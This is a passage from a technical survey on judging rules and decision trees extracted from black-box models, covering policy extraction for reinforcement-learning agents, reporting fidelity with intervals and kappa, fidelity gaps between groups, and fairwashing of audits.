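
For agents, the black box is usually a neural network that computes the policy, and rules can imitate it as they would a classifier. Fidelity is still the share of states in which the two choose the same action, but accuracy has no direct equivalent. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but nobody records the correct action for a car at a particular point on the road. Several actions may be equally good, and the result of one may depend on what the agent does a hundred steps later. Bewley therefore replaces accuracy with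 the expected return when the rules control the agent. The dilemma remains because rules that faithfully copy a bad policy will produce a low return.

### Fidelity depends on the states compared

Suppose a black box drives a car around a track in 1,000 steps. At each step it either holds its speed or brakes, and it earns one point for every step on the road. It brakes only at step 500, where a sharp bend begins. The extracted rule is "always hold speed".

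When this rule drives, the car leaves the road at the bend and slides for 100 more steps before the run ends. The black box would have braked in every one of those off-road states. The rule's fidelity therefore depends on where one measures it:

| States compared | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Those the black box visits | 999 of 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Those the rule visits | 499 of 600 | 83.2% |
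| The start of the bend only | 0 of 1 | 0% |

The rule earns 500 points and the black box earns 1,000. A second set of rules brakes at the bend but also brakes needlessly at 100 steps on the straight, losing one point each time. Its fidelity on the black box's states is only 90%, but it earns 900 points.

For a classifier, a fidelity of 99.9% guarantees that the rules' accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the black box's. The guarantee for an agent is much weaker, because the two are sure to stay on the same course only until their first disagreement. If they disagree on a share ε of the states that the black box visits, the chance of any disagreement during a run of T steps is at most Tε. When rewards are never negative, this gives:

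```
difference in expected return ≤ T · ε · (largest possible return)
```

With 1,000 steps, fidelity must reach 99.999% before this formula guarantees a return within 1% of the maximum. At 99.9%, it guarantees nothing.

Bewley distinguishes the same three versions of fidelity, measured on the states the black box visits, the states the rules visit, or states selected for a particular question. To explain an agent, he would normally use the first, though an auditor worried about bends could reasonably select states from bends. He also warns against comparing the two policies' actions at the same moment of separate runs, because the policies may be in different states by then.

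Two policies can earn the same return in completely different ways, so a similar return doesn't show that the rules describe the black box. One could instead compare how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there. A perfect match on this measure means that the policies are identical, but short rules rarely match perfectly. Bewley notes that a closer match doesn't necessarily improve fidelity or return.

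He distinguishes rules that replace an agent from rules that explain it, and argues that nobody should judge an explanation by letting it drive in the agent's place. This is too strict. A low return wouldn't prove that the explanation is bad, but in the example the crash would immediately reveal that the rules omit an action, which their 99.9% fidelity had hidden.

### The Mario and driving experiments

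Bewley cites two experiments in which high fidelity and high return did not go together. In the first, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) extracted soft decision trees from a network that played a Mario game, in order to interpret the network. A soft tree weighs many inputs at each branching point and can follow several branches at once, in different proportions. According to Bewley, the trees' average reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and increasing the depth from six levels to seven doubled the size of the tree but brought no improvement.

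He takes this as a clear illustration of the difference between fidelity and return. The illustration would be clearer if he also reported how fidelity changed with depth, because if the deeper tree was no more faithful, the two measures levelled off together.

Bewley ran the second experiment with Lawry and Richards. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020), they extracted trees from two controllers for simulated traffic, then used the trees to drive. Bewley later wrote that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, even though the largest agreed with the controller on over 99.9% of unseen test cases.

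The original paper supports a weaker claim. Both controllers were hand-written programs, not trained networks. One was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves, so another tree could copy it almost exactly. The other used a kind of feedback that no finite tree can reproduce, and fidelity to it did not rise above about 97.5%. The 99.9% figure can therefore apply only to the first controller.

Bewley and colleagues wrote that trees of intermediate size appeared to fail less often than the largest, where a failure meant a collision or a traffic standstill. They suggested that smaller trees change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly. But over a wide range of sizes, the trees averaged only one or two failures per 100 runs when copying the first controller and three or four when copying the second. At such low rates, a tree that fails half as often as another may have had only one failure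 instead of two, which could easily be chance.

### How VIPER chooses and weights its training states

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted controllers whose safety they could prove. Their method, VIPER, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. It works in rounds:

1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. This is the black box in the first round and the latest tree in every later one.
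2. Query the black box for its action in each recorded state, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how costly a wrong action would be there.
4. Draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and grow a new tree from it.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that does best in validation.

The first two steps come from an older method, DAgger. In the driving example, they would add the 100 off-road states to the data, all labelled "brake", so the next tree could learn what to do there. Collecting states only from the black box's runs would miss these states.

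The weights are VIPER's own addition:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a)
```

V(s) is the black box's estimate of its return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if it takes action a there and then continues as usual. On a straight step, the worst action loses one point, so the weight is 1. At the bend, the worst action loses the remaining 500 points, so the weight is 500. The bend makes up 0.1% of the states in one of the black box's runs but a third of the weighted training set, so a tree that gets the bend wrong no longer fits the data well.

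Bastani and colleagues justify the weights by showing that the black box's expected return minus the tree's exactly equals the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the tree's own run, where a is the tree's action. The rule that never brakes loses 500 points at the bend, and the one that brakes too often loses 100 points, one step at a time. Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which one policy disagrees with the black box at a single step and earns nothing, while another disagrees at every step but one and loses less than one point.

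This result also implies that the tree gains when it chooses a better action than the black box, because V(s) − Q(s, a) is then negative. But VIPER always labels the state with the black box's action, so it never trains the tree to make such improvements.

On the Atari game Pong, the weighting made the trees far smaller. These are the smallest trees that reached each score:

| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
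|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with three nodes earned the maximum reward for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Controlling a simulated running robot took a tree with 9,757 nodes, which earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Other tests found less benefit from the weights. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compared VIPER with an unweighted version of DAgger, using trees up to eight levels deep. On a longer and harder version of the pole task, VIPER averaged 480 out of 500 and the unweighted version 476. VIPER did slightly worse than the unweighted version at landing a simulated spacecraft.

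Collecting training states by running the tree makes sense if the tree will replace the agent as the controller, but it makes less sense if the tree is only an explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to build a tree meant to replicate an agent faithfully, so the training data include states that the tree reached. A small tree may then use some of its branches for states the agent never reaches.

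### Proofs about the tree and proofs about the agent

Trees suit safety proofs because a computer can check them quickly. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change before the Pong tree changed its action. This took under three seconds per state, while a leading tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's 769 nodes are too many for most people to read, but a computer can complete the proof without anyone reading the tree.

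Bewley objects that the paper analyses the tree to prove properties of the black box. He doubts such proofs are valid, because the tree learned from states it visited itself, and the black box may visit different ones. The warning is sound, but he misdescribes the paper, which proves properties of the tree, the controller that is meant to be used.

One of the paper's experiments shows why the warning matters. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. A program that searched for counterexamples then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so an auditor who used the tree to judge the network would have reported the fault wrongly. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one node at the top and then proved that the repaired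 tree never loses, but the proof doesn't show the same for the network.

Training the tree on the black box's own states wouldn't remove this problem. A proof covers every state in some range, including rare ones, and a single disagreement between the tree and the black box can be enough to make the proof fail for the black box.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) raises the same question. It extracts a separate tree for each of several cooperating agents. At a depth of 15, each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes. The paper measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out state–action pairs. Even if fidelity is high, a proof about the trees protects the system only if the trees replace the networks or agree with them on every state that matters.

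### Trees trained directly for reward

Someone who wants a readable controller may not need a black box. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPOT* that a small tree may waste its limited capacity by copying a complicated policy. Suppose a network earns 100 points by driving a short, winding route, and a longer, straight route earns 95. A tree with a few rules may crash if it tries to copy the network on the winding route, though a tree of that size could drive the straight one. Weighting the states wouldn't help, because the labels would still train the tree to follow the winding route.

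Decision trees are hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning because it improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, while a tree changes in jumps. Marton and colleagues address this problem with SYMPOL. The tree makes yes/no decisions when it acts, but the training procedure treats those decisions as if they changed smoothly, so it can calculate which way to adjust them.

They compared SYMPOL with trees copied from networks on ten tasks, averaging five training runs with five test episodes each. Higher numbers are better, and VIPER can't handle the two tasks with continuous actions:

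| Task | Trained for reward | Copied, DAgger | Copied, VIPER | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −80 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | −169 | 241 |
| Driving up a hill | 94 | 96 | – | 95 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −854 | – | −191 |
| Crossing a room from a random start | 0.964 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.963 |
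| Finding a gap in lava, larger room | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.760 |

On the other three tasks, all the trees in this comparison were within 0.02 of one another. The trees trained for reward were therefore better than the copies on five tasks and about as good on the rest. They were also smaller, averaging 50 nodes on the first five tasks, compared with 292 for the DAgger copies. But they were still far worse than the network at landing the spacecraft, so choosing a readable controller for that task would mean giving up performance.

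A tree trained this way can be read directly, and reading one revealed a fault. In a task where the goal and the patches of lava were fixed, the tree had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but it had not learned to look for the goal. It got stuck when Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava. Unreadable policies failed in the same way, but discovering their failure required a suitable test. Retraining the tree on varied layouts fixed the problem.

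More recent work does not settle how general this advantage is. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the conclusion about SYMPOL in almost the same words, so it is not independent confirmation. *SPOT* improves a different approach, which searches mathematically for the best small tree. It alternates between calculating each state's return under the current tree and finding the tree whose actions are best given those returns. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT reaches the best policy under certain conditions, one of which is that a tree of the allowed size can express that policy.

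Xiong and colleagues tested *SPOT* on nine tasks with trees of at most eight rules, against an earlier search method from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). With an hour for each method, *SPOT* did better on five tasks and worse on four. A second version, which started from a solution found by the earlier method, did better on five, equally well on one and worse on three. Its return was 20% lower on a task in which a tiger hunts an antelope, although Xiong and colleagues call this version consistently better. They didn't include VIPER or any other copying method, so the results provide little evidence about whether training for reward beats copying. The largest task had fewer than 8,000 states, far fewer than most problems that require a neural network.

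Copying also works well in some recent studies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) extracted about 40,000 simpler policies of several kinds and found that they almost always matched the original on simple control tasks. The trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which could have up to 1,024 leaves, performed about as well as their networks in most environments but much worse on two simulated robots, a runner and a walker. On a spacecraft-landing task, the tree did much better than its network, possibly because the network had overfitted.

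Tree size probably explains much of the difference between these results and SYMPOL's. A copied tree with hundreds of leaves can reproduce most of the network's behavior, so copying is still a sensible way to get a controller that will be checked by computer. If people have to read the tree, it must be much smaller, and training it directly for reward is the better first choice.

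## Measuring and reporting fidelity and accuracy

Readers may want to use extracted rules for a purpose their author did not have in mind. One fidelity score and one accuracy score rarely give them enough information, but a few more numbers from the same test cases usually do.

### A reporting procedure

For a classifier, a full report takes six steps:

1. Set aside test cases that play no part in training the black box, extracting the rules or choosing between versions of them.
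2. Fit baseline rules to the true labels of the training data, with the same form and size limit as the extracted rules.
3. Give the accuracy of the black box, the extracted rules and the baseline, and the fidelity of both sets of rules, all with intervals.
4. Give the number of rules and conditions, and explain how the scores treat cases that no rule covers.
5. Count agreements and disagreements separately for the cases the black box gets right and the cases it gets wrong.
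6. Repeat the fidelity figures for each answer the black box can give and for each group of people its decisions affect.

Measuring fidelity on separate test cases prevents a program from scoring well just by fitting the training cases closely. Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, used a method that guarantees 100% fidelity on the training cases. On test cases, the fidelity of their most accurate rules fell to 90.7% for a DNA problem and 88.3% for a sonar problem.

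They also repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times. Each round divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Unlike a single test set, this shows how much the results change with the training data.

Their results table covers 25 datasets and includes most of the figures a reader needs, but it pairs the most accurate model on each dataset with the most accurate rules, which often came from a different model. On a small dataset about labour contracts, the best model was right on 95.1% of cases and the best rules on 89.6%, with a fidelity of 95.4%. Rules that agree with a model on 95.4% of cases can be at most 4.6 percentage points less accurate than that model, but the gap here is 5.5 points. The fidelity figure refers to a different model, a set of boosted trees, whose accuracy is missing from that row. A report should always give the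 accuracy of the black box that the rules came from.

Picking the best of many results also inflates the score. Suppose 17 sets of rules are all truly right on 84% of cases, and each has its own test set of 1,000 cases. The best of them will score about 86% on average. Testing all 17 on the same cases reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, so the final figures should come from cases that nobody used to pick the best set.

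The size of a rule set depends on the number of conditions as well as the number of rules. For a German credit dataset, Bologna and Hayashi obtained about 85 rules with an average of 5.4 conditions each, or roughly 460 conditions in total. They also point out that ordered lists contain hidden conditions, because each "else if" applies only when no earlier rule has applied. To understand the tenth rule, a reader has to keep the first nine in mind.

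When no rule covered a test case, or the rules that covered it gave different answers, they used the black box's answer. This is reasonable in practice, but it can inflate fidelity. If rules cover 800 of 1,000 cases and agree with the black box on 720 of them, their fidelity is 90% on the cases they cover. Counting the other 200 as agreements raises it to 92%.

They also report accuracy on only the cases where the rules and the model agree. For one breast cancer dataset, this raised the accuracy of the rules from 96.7% to 97.5%, slightly above the model's 97.2%. A doctor can use the higher figure to judge how far to trust an answer that both give. It doesn't show that the rules predict better than the model, because it leaves out the cases where they differ.

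### Two sets of rules with the same fidelity

Suppose a black box with two possible answers is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases. Two sets of rules, A and B, each disagree with it on 80 cases:

| Rules | Black box right: agree | Black box right: disagree | Black box wrong: agree | Black box wrong: disagree | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 830 | 70 | 90 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
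| B | 880 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

A is right on 830 + 10 cases and B on 880 + 60, because both gain from disagreeing with a wrong answer.

B is the better replacement for the black box because it makes 60 errors instead of 100. A is more useful to an auditor because it reproduces 90 of the black box's 100 errors, while B reproduces only 40. But A also makes 70 errors that the black box doesn't, so an auditor who finds a mistake in A should check whether the black box makes it too.

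An approximate 95% interval for a share p measured on n independent cases is:

```
p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

Fidelity is 92% ± 1.7 points for both sets, and accuracy is 84% ± 2.3 for A and 94% ± 1.5 for B. The share of errors reproduced is less certain, at 90% ± 6 for A and 40% ± 10 for B, because it is estimated from only 100 errors. Halving B's interval to about 5 points would take roughly 370 errors, or about 3,700 test cases.

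Comparing the rules with the black box needs a different formula because both answered the same cases. If the rules correct g of the black box's answers and spoil l of them, the difference in accuracy is:

```
(g − l)/n ± 1.96 · √( g + l − (g − l)²/n ) / n
```

For B, g is 60 and l is 20, so B is 4 percentage points more accurate than the black box, with an interval from 2.3 to 5.7.

Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) took several measurements from each prompt in an experiment on language models, so they calculated intervals by resampling whole prompts 1,000 times. A hospital with several visits per patient should likewise resample patients, because treating every visit as independent could make the interval too narrow.

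### Agreement beyond chance

If a black box says "no" in 95% of cases, the rule "always no" has a fidelity of 0.95, although it says nothing about when the black box says "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

```
kappa = (fidelity − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

The expected agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own rate of yes and no answers but their answers were independent. For "always no" it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

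Suppose the black box predicts "yes" for 50 of 1,000 cases. A second set of rules also predicts "yes" for 50 cases, 30 of which are the same. It disagrees with the black box on 40 cases, so its fidelity is 0.96, compared with 0.95 for "always no". The agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which gives a kappa of 0.58. Measuring fidelity separately for each answer shows the difference more clearly, since the second set reproduces 60% of the black box's "yes" predictions and "always no" reproduces none.

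Datasets used to test machine learning often have imbalanced classes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, the most common class made up more than 70% of the cases in ten of 49 datasets, and 93% in one of those ten.

Kappa doesn't remove the agreement that comes from both models being right. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of cases and make their errors independently, on data with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. They agree on 82% of cases and have a kappa of 0.64, though neither was fitted to the other. A report that gives kappa therefore needs the baseline fitted to true labels as well.

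Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, tested such a baseline on 30 datasets. They trained random forests, XGBoost models and support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest margin they can. They then learned rules in four ways, first from the true labels and then from the black-box labels. Averaging the four ways gives these kappas with the black box on test cases:

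| Black box | Rules fitted to true labels | Rules fitted to black-box labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Kozielski and colleagues conclude that rules approximate a black-box model better when fitted to the model's labels than to the true labels. For random forests and XGBoost, this is true only on the training cases. The likely reason is that these models had almost memorised their training labels, since on those cases one version of the rules fitted to true labels had a kappa of 0.99 with the random forests and 0.97 with XGBoost.

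### Lower fidelity for some groups

Average fidelity can also be high when the rules describe the black box well for most people but badly for a few. If fidelity is 94% for 800 people and 84% for another 200, the average is 92%. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes two measures of these differences between groups. The first is how far fidelity for the worst-off group falls below the average, which is 8 points in this example. The second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, which is 10 points.

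Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on two kinds of black box, using data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They divided people by sex in two of the datasets and by race in the other two. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. They scored fidelity in three ways, so the two figures may not refer to the same score. The methods included explanations of single cases as well as surrogates for the whole model, so the figures don't apply only to rules.

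Giving more weight to the neglected groups when training the explanation reduced the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them. In a simulation, Balagopalan and colleagues also found that larger gaps may make people's decisions less accurate for some groups than for others. They did not examine combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, because the samples would have been too small. Small samples are a problem for anyone who reports fidelity by group. In the example above, the 84% for 200 people has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

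### Rules that hide unfair decisions

A company can exploit this weakness of averages. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as giving people the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In the paper's scenario, a company with an unfair black box expects an audit, so it extracts rules that look fairer and shows those to the auditor.

They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable answer. Their program, LaundryML, labels a set of cases with the black box and then searches for rule lists that minimise:

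```
(1 − β) · (share of disagreements with the black box)
   + β · (unfairness of the rules)
   + λ · (number of rules)
```

Raising β puts more weight on looking fair. The program produces many rule lists, and the company can pick the most convenient one. On census data about income and on criminal records from Florida, Aïvodji and colleagues found rule lists that had high fidelity and were considerably less unfair than the black boxes the lists described.

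High fidelity does little to ensure that extracted rules reveal a black box's unfairness to a small group. Suppose a black box approves 30% of 900 majority applicants and 10% of 100 minority applicants. The extracted rules make the same decisions, except that they approve 20 more minority applicants. They therefore approve 30% of each group, and the gap in approval rates falls from 20 percentage points to zero, yet fidelity is still 98%.

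In this case, reporting fidelity by group would reveal the problem, because fidelity is only 80% for the minority. But rules can be equally faithful for two groups and still understate the gap between them. Suppose a black box approves 30% of men and 20% of women. For men, the rules change 4% of all cases from approval to refusal and 2% from refusal to approval. For women, they change 6% of all cases from refusal to approval. Fidelity is 94% for both groups, but the rules approve 28% of men and 26% of women, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2.

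Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general relation behind this example. The gap between the two groups' approval rates under the rules, minus the same gap under the black box, equals the difference between the groups' average errors. An error counts as positive when the rules change a refusal to an approval and negative when they change an approval to a refusal. Ordinary fidelity ignores this direction, so a report should give each group's approval rate under both the black box and the rules.

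An auditor who can query the black box should measure unfairness directly from its outputs rather than infer it from rules. If the company provides only its rules and its own fidelity score, the auditor can't rule out fairwashing.

### The same answers for different reasons

Suppose a black box refuses loans to people with low savings, and the extracted rule refuses loans to people who rent. If every renter in the test data has low savings and every homeowner has high savings, the rule has a fidelity of 100%. But the rule would mislead a renter, because it implies that saving more money wouldn't help them get the loan, when it would. No score on the original test cases can reveal this difference, but querying the black box about a renter with high savings would.

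Kozielski and colleagues therefore compared the inputs used by the rule and the black box, as well as their answers. For each case, they listed the inputs named in the rule and the same number of inputs that mattered most to the black box. They then divided the number of inputs the lists shared by the number of distinct inputs across both lists. If a rule uses age and income while the black box relies most on age and debt, the overlap is one third.

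For rules extracted in the usual way, the average overlap was 0.18 for random forests, 0.24 for XGBoost and 0.25 for support vector machines. Kappas for agreement in answers were typically above 0.8. When Kozielski and colleagues made the program start with the black box's most important inputs, the average overlap rose to between 0.68 and 0.76, but fidelity fell somewhat.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The first comparison used one ranking of inputs for the whole dataset, but a black box may rely on different inputs in a particular case. The improved rules had an advantage because the program built them from the same ranking used to score them. The low overlaps are still a good reason not to treat a rule's conditions as the basis for the black box's predictions without further testing.

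### Four tests on tabular foundation models

A stricter approach is to interfere with the black box and see whether the rule still describes it. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, from May 2026, includes this among its four tests of a rule. The networks it studies take in a whole labelled table and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The rules that describe them are not if-then rules:

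- Under the vote rule, every labelled row votes for its own label, with a weight equal to the attention the network gives that row at one layer.
- Under the prototype rule, one averages the network's internal representations of the rows in each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row.

The paper sets the cut-offs at a correlation of 0.85 for probabilities, three percentage points for accuracy and a kappa of 0.8 for answers. It reports these results for three families of models, TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra:

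| Model and task | Rule | Probabilities | Accuracy | Answers | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, fewer classes | Vote | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes | Vote | Fail | Borderline | Borderline | Pass |
| TabPFNv2, numerical outputs | Vote | Pass | Pass | Does not apply | Pass |
| TabICL, classes | Prototype | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| TabICLv2, numerical outputs | Prototype | Fail | Fail | Does not apply | Pass |
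| Mitra, classes | Vote | Pass | Borderline | Pass | Pass |

Some of these passes are weaker than they look. Over all 49 classification datasets, the vote rule was right on 80.4% of cases and TabPFNv2 on 85.4%, a larger difference than the test allows. The rule passes on accuracy only when datasets with many classes are excluded. The "borderline" result for Mitra is a difference of 4.5 points, which the paper's text counts as a failure. The paper also says the joint standard was met on 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and 43 for TabICLv2, but its appendix shows these counts cover only the tests of probabilities and accuracy.

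The stated test was to preserve only the parts of the network that the rule names, and the intervention on TabPFNv2 doesn't quite match it either. The researchers instead gave every row equal attention at the layer named in the vote rule, and accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what one gets by always choosing the most common class. This shows that the network depends on that layer's attention, but not that the attention is enough to produce the answers. The researchers accept that other parts may contribute when there are many classes.

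The correlation test is also limited, because two sets of probabilities can rise and fall together while one is much too high or too low. The prototype rule passed all four tests for TabICLv2, but its stated confidence differed from its actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for the network. Anyone who plans to use a rule's probabilities should check their calibration separately.

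In the same experiments, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 agreed on 93% of labels but reached them in different ways. The vote rule was only 47% accurate when applied to TabICLv2, and the prototype rule was only 52% accurate when applied to TabPFNv2. The difference matters in practice. On 24 datasets, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra were each about 88% accurate. Replacing each number in a table by its rank within its column lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 10 for TabICLv2, but by less than half a point for Mitra.

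### Agreement on answers and on what matters

Chlenski and colleagues asked whether researchers can study an open language model to learn about a closed one that they can only query. They compared eleven models on 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no", then removed one sentence at a time from the passage and recorded how much this changed.

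For a typical pair of models, one model's preferences explained 72% of the variation in the other's. The figure was only 45% for the effects of removing sentences and 17% for the effects of removing single words. Random variation between runs can't explain the low figure for sentences, because repeated runs of the same models agreed on at least 91% of the variation.

Much of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. The figures for preferences and for the effects of sentences were 50% and 43% among questions whose correct answer was "yes", and 41% and 43% among those whose correct answer was "no". When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models got right, the order reversed, and the models agreed more on which sentences mattered than on how strongly they favoured the answer. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because selecting those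 questions leaves less variation in preferences to explain.

None of these models was a set of rules extracted from another, so the percentages don't apply to rule extraction. But one can use the same method to compare extracted rules with the black box, by changing a single input in many test cases and seeing how the output of each changes. For rules that output only a class, one would compare how often each one's predicted class changes.

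A high average may not hold for a particular case. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o. The prediction was right 82% of the time when removing one sentence greatly weakened Qwen's own answer, but 47% of the time on the other questions. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the reliable cases.

Few researchers make comparisons of this kind. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model. Most measured fidelity and accuracy, but fewer compared the copy's explanations with the original's. Other ways to look beyond a model's answers include Bonasera and Carrizosa's structural comparison with random forests and Liu and Yang's planted flaws.

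### Claims to check

| Faulty claim | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|
| The rules are accurate, so they explain the black box well. | Set B was right on 94% of cases but left out 60 of the black box's 100 errors. |
| The rules are faithful, so they predict well. | A faithful copy of a poor model predicts poorly. |
| The rules have 100% fidelity. | The figure may come from training cases, or may count cases that no rule covers as agreements. |
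| Fidelity is 95%, so the rules capture how the black box decides. | "Always no" can reach 95%. |
| Fidelity is high, so the extraction worked. | Rules fitted to the true labels may agree with the black box just as often. |
| The rules are more accurate than the black box. | The lead may be chance, or the result of picking the best of many versions on the test cases. |
| One method's rules are more faithful than another's. | The black boxes may differ. Across 17 kinds of model, Bologna and Hayashi found higher fidelity where the rules were simpler, perhaps because those models were easier to copy. |
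| The rules treat two groups alike, so the black box does too. | At 98% fidelity, rules can hide a gap of 20 percentage points. |
| The rules use race, so the black box does too. | Rules can reproduce the same answers from different, correlated inputs. |
| The rule matched the black box in every test case, so it shows what would change a decision. | The test cases may never separate the input in the rule from the one the black box uses. |
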